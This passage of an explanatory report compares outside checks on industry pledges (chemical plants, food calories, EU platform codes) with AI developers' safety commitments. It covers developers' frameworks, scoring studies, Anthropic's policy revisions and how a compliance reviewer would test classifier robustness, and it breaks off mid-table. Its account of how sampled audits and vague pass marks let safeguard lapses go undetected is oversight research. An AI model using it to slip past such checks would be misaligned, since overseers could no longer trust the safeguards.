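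Version 2 ultimately let companies claim emissions reductions only for changes in their own inventory. NewClimate Institute worried about the new standard's flexibility but still called it "a mature framework". The procedure that SBTi set out on 12 April seems to have limited what the trustees could do alone. It lets them reject a standard that the Technical Council has approved, but not adopt one that the council has rejected.

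## What happened when other industries had their own pledges checked?

The American chemical industry added compulsory outside certification to its companies' existing pledge, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents. Outsiders measured results more directly for food companies that promised to sell fewer calories and for online platforms that made promises to the European Union. The food companies beat their target and the platforms improved for several years, but it is unclear whether the pledges or the checks caused either result.

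### A pledge without numbers

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but required no specific results. Companies were supposed to keep reducing their waste and emissions, but the code didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the industry's trade association had never expelled one for falling short.

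King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same sector. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to carry a privacy seal.

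After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members but only about 2 points at members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have made the easy cuts earlier. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself, using only the years from 1990, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

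Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but didn't affect pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. For example, if local politicians press a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, joining costs the company less because it has to make some of the cuts anyway. But that pressure shouldn't change emissions at its Louisiana plant.

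Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, based on data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly three and a half years behind where they would otherwise have been.

The method fails if a company learns to cut pollution in New Jersey and then uses the same technique in Louisiana. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the model. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in several others. None of these estimates suggests that the uncertified pledge reduced pollution.

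### Safety may have been different

The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

That figure is probably too high. In their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report accidents in 1.6% of yearly observations for members' plants and 1.1% for other plants. For membership to have prevented that many accidents, members' plants would have had an accident rate of 4.3% without it, almost four times the rate elsewhere. A gap that large is hard to believe, even if members ran more dangerous plants. The estimate was also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. When the researchers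 matched members' plants with similar ones instead, the estimated reduction dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Still, a pledge might well do more for safety than for pollution. An accident costs a company money even if nobody remembers what it promised. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate, whereas cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal. A serious accident is also hard to hide and expensive, so in the earlier condition, p × L ≥ A, *p* and *L* are high even without a verifier. *A*, the cost of doing better, is fairly low.

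Responsible Care also required chief executives to sign their companies' safety reports and discuss their records with other chief executives. If this got them to pay more attention to safety, the pledge could have prevented accidents without an outside check.

### Adding the outside check

The association first tried a milder check, peer review. From 1996, a company could invite people from other chemical companies to review its management systems. Campaigners tested members' openness before and after peer review began, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In 1992 they telephoned 192 plants with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share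 the information.

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by outside auditors. A programme executive responded to Lenox's criticism of the programme, reported in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

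In these compliance reviews, the auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check whether it had a working system for setting goals, assigning responsibility and tracking progress. If Aldern belonged to such a scheme, an auditor would check that it had a goal for reducing the fumes from its varnish and that someone reviewed progress, but a goal of cutting the fumes by 1% would pass.

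This is the closest available test of adding a check to an existing pledge. In studies of climate targets, companies usually choose whether to have a target validated. Here the companies had already made the pledge, and their association imposed the check on all of them at about the same time. Members still differed from non-members, but researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed after the check began.

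*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held under several methods of accounting for selection.

That doesn't rule out a modest effect. A preliminary version from December 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covered 935 plants. Its main estimate was a rise in air emissions of about 5% relative to non-members, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 26%. A cut as large as the roughly 9% that researchers have estimated for validated climate targets could therefore have gone undetected.

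The yearly estimates in that draft are more consistent with an effect. Members' emissions were about 10% higher than expected in 2005 and about 12% lower in 2010. Certification may have taken several years to work, but the recession that began in the same period may have reduced output more at members' plants than elsewhere. Another early version from 2013 apparently found a clearer benefit, since Li and colleagues cited it as evidence that members cut pollution more after certification. The published study did not confirm this.

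Certification doesn't seem to have prevented accidents either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. But serious accidents are rare. At the rate in the earlier accident study, the data would contain only about 130, too few to detect a small improvement.

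Li and colleagues suggest in their 2014 draft that companies already had good reason to follow the safety rules without an auditor. They also found no significant safety benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010. Either the early gains had faded or the rest of the industry had caught up.

Some studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certification, are more encouraging. Two of the more careful ones found that certified plants cut pollution more than others, according to the 2013 draft on emissions. But those plants had chosen to get certified, so selection may explain the difference. Even if the checks did help them, similar checks may do little for companies that are required to accept them.

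Andrew King has a more positive view of the reform. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have encouraged the association to bring in outside auditors, but the later studies give little sign that the auditors reduced pollution.

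The American Chemistry Council still publishes favourable results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 member facilities and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting such pollutants. When the number of reporting facilities changes this much, it is hard to tell how much any one plant has improved. The figures also don't show what certification contributed, since companies outside the association may have improved just as much.

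### Food companies that beat their target

Unlike Responsible Care, the food industry's calorie pledge set a clear numerical target. In 2010, sixteen large food and drink companies, including Coca-Cola, General Mills and Kellogg, made the pledge through an industry group called the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation. They promised to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year in the United States by 2012, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015.

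The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to check whether the food companies had met their pledge. The researchers combined sales data from shops with the nutrition information on packages, so they didn't have to rely on the companies' own totals. The companies neither chose nor paid the researchers.

Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, found that the companies sold 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and 54.0 trillion in 2012. The fall of 6.4 trillion, or 78 calories per person per day, was more than six times what the companies had promised for 2012.

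The target was easy, though, because 1 trillion calories is only 1.7% of 60.4 trillion. The evaluation also measured the fall from 2007, three years before the companies made the pledge. If sales had fallen steadily from 2007 to 2012, they would have been about 2.6 trillion calories lower by 2009, and the companies would have passed their 2015 target before they announced it.

The recession also led families to spend less on packaged food, and Americans were already drinking less sugary soda. In a second study in 2014, Ng and Popkin looked at what households with children had bought since 2000. They found that purchases from these companies fell no faster after the pledge than expected from earlier trends.

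The companies may still have helped by introducing smaller packages and low-calorie products, and perhaps sales would have recovered without the pledge. But the achievement check couldn't settle this, however accurate the sales data were, because it compared the companies' sales with what they had promised, not with what they would have sold without the pledge.

### Platforms under voluntary codes

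In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. The Commission then arranged for civil society groups and public bodies to test whether the companies did so. In each round of testing, these organisations spent several weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what the platforms did.

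| Monitoring round | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The improvement up to 2020 was large, and the figures came from outside the companies. But there was no comparison group, and the pressure on platforms was growing for other reasons. In 2017, Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal content. The platforms also knew the Commission was running these tests, so they may have handled the test reports better than ordinary ones. Reviews had then become much slower by 2022, although the monitoring had continued.

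The removal rate is also a less reliable measure than the review time, because a platform could raise it by deleting every reported post, including legal ones. To judge removals properly, a verifier would need to check the content of the posts as well as count them.

Compliance with the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which began in 2018, was harder to check. The platforms reported on their own work, and in 2020 a group of European media regulators complained that they couldn't verify the reports without better data. Twitter left the code in 2023, and the code itself set no penalty for leaving.

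### Audits required by law

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, now requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The audit covers their legal duties and any commitments they have made under the EU's codes of conduct. The codes on hate speech and disinformation both became part of this system in 2025, and the disinformation code has been subject to audit since that July.

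The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars firms that recently sold the platform certain other services, limits an auditor to ten years in a row and bans fees that depend on the result. But nobody assigns auditors at random, and the law doesn't require a second team to repeat a sample of their tests.

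The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. Breaking a commitment in a code isn't automatically illegal, but the Commission can consider it when judging whether a platform has done enough to limit the risks it creates.

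Some of the law's duties also leave the auditor a lot of room for judgement. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a platform has published a database of its advertisements, but it is much harder to check whether the platform's measures against a risk to elections are "effective", because the law sets no numerical standard for effectiveness. An auditor who accepts the platform's own definition of "effective" is close to checking a self-set target.

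Platforms can also drop a commitment before anyone audits it. In January 2025 Axios reported that Google had told the Commission it would withdraw from the disinformation code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the new system. Requiring audits may therefore improve how companies carry out the commitments they keep, but lead them to make fewer.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising database and researchers' access to its data. The fine shows that the Commission will use its power to penalize platforms, but it is not evidence that audits lead to penalties, because the investigation began in 2023, before platforms published their first audits.

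### Targets, measurements and penalties

| Case | Who set the target | How measurable it was | What followed a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Each company | Poorly, since the code required no particular cut | Expulsion in theory, though the association had expelled nobody by 2000 |
| Calorie pledge | The companies together | Very well, from sales data | Bad publicity at most |
| EU code on hate speech | The platforms and the Commission | Well for speed, less well for correct removals | Poor results in a public report |
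| Digital Services Act audits | The law, plus commitments that platforms choose | From easily to hardly at all | A plan to correct the problem, and a possible fine for breaking the law |

A measurable target helps outsiders most when the companies don't control how hard it is to meet. The calorie pledge was the easiest to measure, but the companies had set the target so low that missing it would have been surprising. In Responsible Care, the public cared about pollution but the auditors examined management systems, so a company could pass without doing much to meet its goals or cut its emissions.

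None of the three voluntary schemes attached a serious penalty to failure, so they can't show what a check backed by penalties would achieve. The audits under the Digital Services Act come closer to testing this, but the law applied to all the largest platforms within a short time, leaving few similar companies for comparison. The Gujarat experiment, in which the regulator could close a plant, remains the best evidence on combining a check with penalties.

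## What have AI developers promised, and how much of it have outsiders been able to confirm?

AI developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on the risks. Researchers have been able to confirm about half of the promises they examined most closely, using public documents that the companies wrote themselves. Outsiders can usually tell whether a developer has a rule, but seldom whether it follows the rule. Some developers have also loosened their strictest rules.

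### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, report what models can and can't do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

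The July version covered only models more powerful than anything on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. The document was three pages long and didn't specify how much testing would be enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House also created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

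In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their most concrete promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check this by looking for the document. The *Second key update* (2025), a review by independent experts from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' website, counts 12 companies that published frameworks in 2025, but warns that implementation can be mixed. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still had not published a framework.

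### What a safety framework contains

A framework usually consists of risk thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is a good example.

A threshold is an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

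The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But knowing the biology doesn't mean a model could get a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

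Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also restricts who can use the model without these classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and has security measures against theft of the model's weights.

Decision rules set out who judges the evidence and what happens if the safeguards fall short. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that competitors' models create similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

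Anthropic has tried to put a number on one threshold, which concerns AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Suppose that developers normally triple their computing power in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together multiply the effective scale of training by nine. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one:

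9 × 9 = 81

Even this threshold leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI is progressing, how fast it would progress without AI's help, and whether the speed-up is likely to continue. Under the July 2026 revision, the threshold isn't reached if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to a third of its old speed without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to that speed, they would have tripled the speed of progress without reaching the threshold.

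### Sixteen companies and 30 questions

To find out whether companies had kept their White House commitments, Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One was whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model weights. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point for each question if its documents contained enough evidence to answer yes.

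The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
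| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two averages because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the results table gives it full marks. Protecting weights ranks last under either average.

The top figure of 92% is inflated because companies that don't make audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

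Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of the answers before the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes at random about half the time would agree on about 50%. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the promises, because it is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "protect children".

The bigger problem is that companies get no credit for measures they don't disclose. Google got no point for a programme to detect insider threats, though a company of its size probably has one. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. The low score for protecting model weights therefore shows that outsiders can't confirm the protection, which may be much better than the score implies.

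The scores can also be too generous, because companies got credit for a helpful step even when they also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. As with climate targets, the companies that scored best may have been the ones whose plans already matched the commitments. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better.

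### Newer grades

These scores are now nearly two years old. The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas:

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
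| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades can't show whether companies have kept more of their promises since 2024, because the experts mostly applied their own views of good practice. A developer that followed a weak framework perfectly could still get a poor grade. In the terms used for Aldern, the furniture maker, the index mixes a compliance review with an adequacy review, and readers can't separate the two.

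The index improves on the earlier scores in one way, by letting companies fill gaps in the public evidence through a survey, which five of the nine answered. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Protecting model weights was the promise with the weakest public evidence in 2024, and outsiders still couldn't check it in 2026. The institute didn't try to grade how much companies invest in this protection, because they rarely disclose it.

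The institute also has strong views about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Few companies trying to build superintelligence would endorse that. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

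Four companies appear in both studies and rank in nearly the same order, though Anthropic is first in one and OpenAI is first in the other. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both studies give companies credit for publishing documents.

### How to keep a rule by changing it

A company can avoid breaking its own rule by changing it first. If in 2029 Aldern raised its 2030 target from 58,000 to 70,000 tonnes, it could emit 70,000 tonnes and still pass the achievement check.

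In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

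Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it will keep up its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. But it promises to delay its most powerful models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, only in certain situations:

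| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are as good |
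| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a situation that the promises in Anthropic's policy don't cover, and it may well be the most likely one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In the announcement, Anthropic added that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security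 against theft "currently not possible".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) stresses that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. So readers who thought Anthropic had bound itself to stop had misread the policy, although Karnofsky accepts that it easily gave that impression.

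The critics think Anthropic and its competitors have given up the most important part of their frameworks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. They called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks in general. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

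The argument about competition is strong, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The argument about unclear thresholds is weaker, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can act as if it is, and Anthropic says it did so. It also says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. If that is right, the stricter promise changed what the company did, at least while it was not too hard to keep.

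As with SBTi's relaxed cuts, a modest promise that a company keeps may do more good than a strict one that it abandons. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and the new policy leaves out the case where it would hurt most, when a competitor is reckless. Anthropic did explain the change publicly and keeps the old versions online, unlike the companies whose climate targets simply disappeared.

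### Smaller changes and alleged breaches

Most revisions attract much less attention. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Two months later it activated the third level, ASL-3, for the first time. In February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined, so it would probably have broken the old promise. It said it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

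In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a foreign state. Before the change, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which is plausible. Still, a compliance review in June would have checked the company against an easier standard than a review in April.

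In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of tests three days late, changed a set of tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and designed one set of tests without the required safety margin. It judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk.

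Three of the four also led to changes in the policy. After missing the three-month deadline by three days, Anthropic extended it to six months. It said the short deadline had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. That may be true, but nobody outside the company could check whether six months was a better interval or only easier to meet.

*Time* reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing details of its safety tests. Google had published those details weeks after the release. It replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

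Such disputes are hard to settle, partly because many frameworks leave the final decision to the company's leaders. If a framework lets executives approve a release despite a bad test result, doing so doesn't violate the framework. The index's reviewers complain that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

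### Which promises can outsiders count?

Aldern's target has a number and a date, so an auditor who trusts the data can say whether the company met it. Some of Anthropic's promises are like this, but others are much harder to check:

| Promise | Number or date | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the risks of its models | Every three to six months | Whether the report is candid and complete |
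| Share the unredacted report with employees | At least 200 people | Very little |
| Commission an outside review of whether it follows its procedures | About once a year | Which procedures to include |
| Keep classifiers at least as robust as the first version | A baseline, but no figure in the policy | How to measure robustness |
| Delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead | None | Whether it has a lead, and whether its safety argument is strong |

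Version 3 has more promises of the first kind than older versions because it adds regular risk reports. This makes it easier to check in some ways, though Anthropic has promised less about when it would stop.

The number in an emissions target measures what people care about. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model this way, so the numbers in a safety framework mostly apply to reports, reviews and deadlines. The chemical industry's auditors, who checked management systems rather than pollution, had a similar problem.

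Goals for safety research can be easy to count but poor measures of results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching ambitious research projects on information security. The launch shows that the work had begun, and Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects. Aldern could likewise have met a goal of launching a project to replace its boilers without replacing any of them.

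Whether a countable promise applies can also depend on a judgement. Anthropic will ask outside reviewers to comment publicly on a risk report within 30 days of receiving it. But it has to arrange such a review only if it concludes both that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and that the public version of the report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

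## What would a verifier of AI safety commitments examine?

A verifier would first need to turn a developer's promises into statements it can test, then examine the developer's documents, staff, computer systems and models. Outsiders have already done serious work inside AI companies, but mostly to check whether a developer was right to call a risk low, rather than whether it followed its own rules. The developers also controlled how much of the evidence the outsiders could publish.

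### Documents, people and systems

One detailed plan for a compliance review comes from Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They sort the reviewer's possible sources of information into four groups:

| Source | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | Who is responsible for what |
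| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether a procedure exists and left a trace |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, following a task from start to finish | How people work in practice |
| Technical | System logs, test results, access to the models | Whether the systems match the documents |

Suppose a framework requires a safety officer to approve each new model before staff can use it. The company's organisation chart lists a safety officer, and an email shows that she approved the latest model on 3 June. But an engineer mentions in an interview that his team was already using the model by then, and the system log records its first use on 20 May. A reviewer who saw only the chart and the email would have concluded that the company had complied.

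### Turning a promise into a test

The reviewer also has to decide what counts as keeping a promise. The method that takes the least work is to grade each promise as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. Readers can then match every grade to a sentence in the framework, but if the sentence is vague, the grade depends mostly on who gives it.

Another method is to break each promise into controls, which are specific steps that a company either takes or doesn't. One example objective from Homewood and colleagues is that a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, stays accurate after the model's release. The controls for it include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls.

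A process maturity framework instead grades how well organised a process is, usually on five levels. A company that has promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous is on the lowest level if it makes few or no forecasts, and on the middle level if it makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this goes further than a compliance review needs to, because the company has to define several levels when only one counts as compliance.

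Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as their first version shows how controls work. A reviewer could use controls like these, which are invented:

| Control | Evidence | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version in working order | The stored program and its old test results | Run it again on a sample of the old tests | The results match the records |
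| Compare each new version with the first before switching it on | Test reports and release logs | Pick 10 of the year's 40 updates at random and compare the dates | All 10 comparisons came before the update |
| Run every covered model behind a classifier, except for approved users | System settings and the list of approved users | Send harmless test requests through ordinary accounts | Every request passes through a classifier |
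| Block attacks at least as well as the first version | Attacks that the reviewer has collected | Try 1,000 attacks on each version | Unclear |

The first three controls are easy to test, but a reviewer who checks only a sample can miss failures. If Anthropic had skipped the comparison for 4 of the 40 updates, a reviewer who checked 10 at random would have a 30% chance of missing all four.

The wording of the last control is too vague. Suppose the first version lets through 20 of 1,000 attacks and the new version lets through 28. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. If the new version fails only when it is significantly worse, it passes, and a smaller test would make passing even easier. If Anthropic has to show that the new version is at most half a point worse, it fails, because the results are compatible with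 its being about two points worse. Even if both versions let through exactly 2% of attacks, the reviewer would need to try about 4,200 attacks on each to show that the new one meets this standard.

The reviewer must also choose the attacks, because a company that chooses the attacks and the margin of error itself largely decides whether it passes. A new classifier may stop every attack known when the first version came out but miss one discovered last month. The first version might miss that attack too, and then Anthropic would have kept its promise even though the protection no longer works.

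Some promises are worded so that a company cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain decisions. Anthropic could have complied without consulting anyone. They recommend replacing such clauses with conditional promises, such as a promise to consult an outside expert within two weeks if the company's own teams disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold.

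### Why a weak framework can pass

A compliance review checks only whether the developer followed its own rules. Suppose a framework requires the developer to test for two days whether a model can help people make biological weapons, after which the chief executive decides whether to release it. If the developer runs the tests, gets alarming results and releases the model anyway, it has still complied with its framework. In an adequacy review, the verifier would object that two days are too short and that the framework lets the chief executive release the model whatever the results.

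Aldern's €20 rule for boilers passed its compliance review in the same way. Strict checks may also lead companies to promise less, as with the EU's codes of conduct. A review can at least expose vague rules if the reviewer lists every promise that was too unclear to test, as Homewood and colleagues suggest.

### From a minimal review to a thorough one

Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of the review, which companies can mix:

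| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | Accounting firm and a specialist in testing AI models | Accounting firm and experts in several fields |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four groups |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A few controls for the main promises | A full set of controls |
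| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties such as governments | A public summary, with details for selected parties |
| Response to failures | No delay to any model | Delays until it complies in a few key areas | Delays until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

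Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version of the review. The reviewer would read organisation charts and board minutes, and the company would then announce that a review had taken place, without having to reveal the result. This might be useful as a rehearsal, but a company could also advertise it as if it were a real check. The more ambitious version includes interviews, so it is the first that could show that the model was in use before it was approved.

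A weakness of yearly reviews is that staff may behave better around the expected date. Homewood and colleagues point out that this becomes an advantage if the review takes place just before a major release, when good behaviour matters most. But a review at that moment can delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose broader audits that combine compliance and adequacy. The auditor would check a developer's claims and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

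| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
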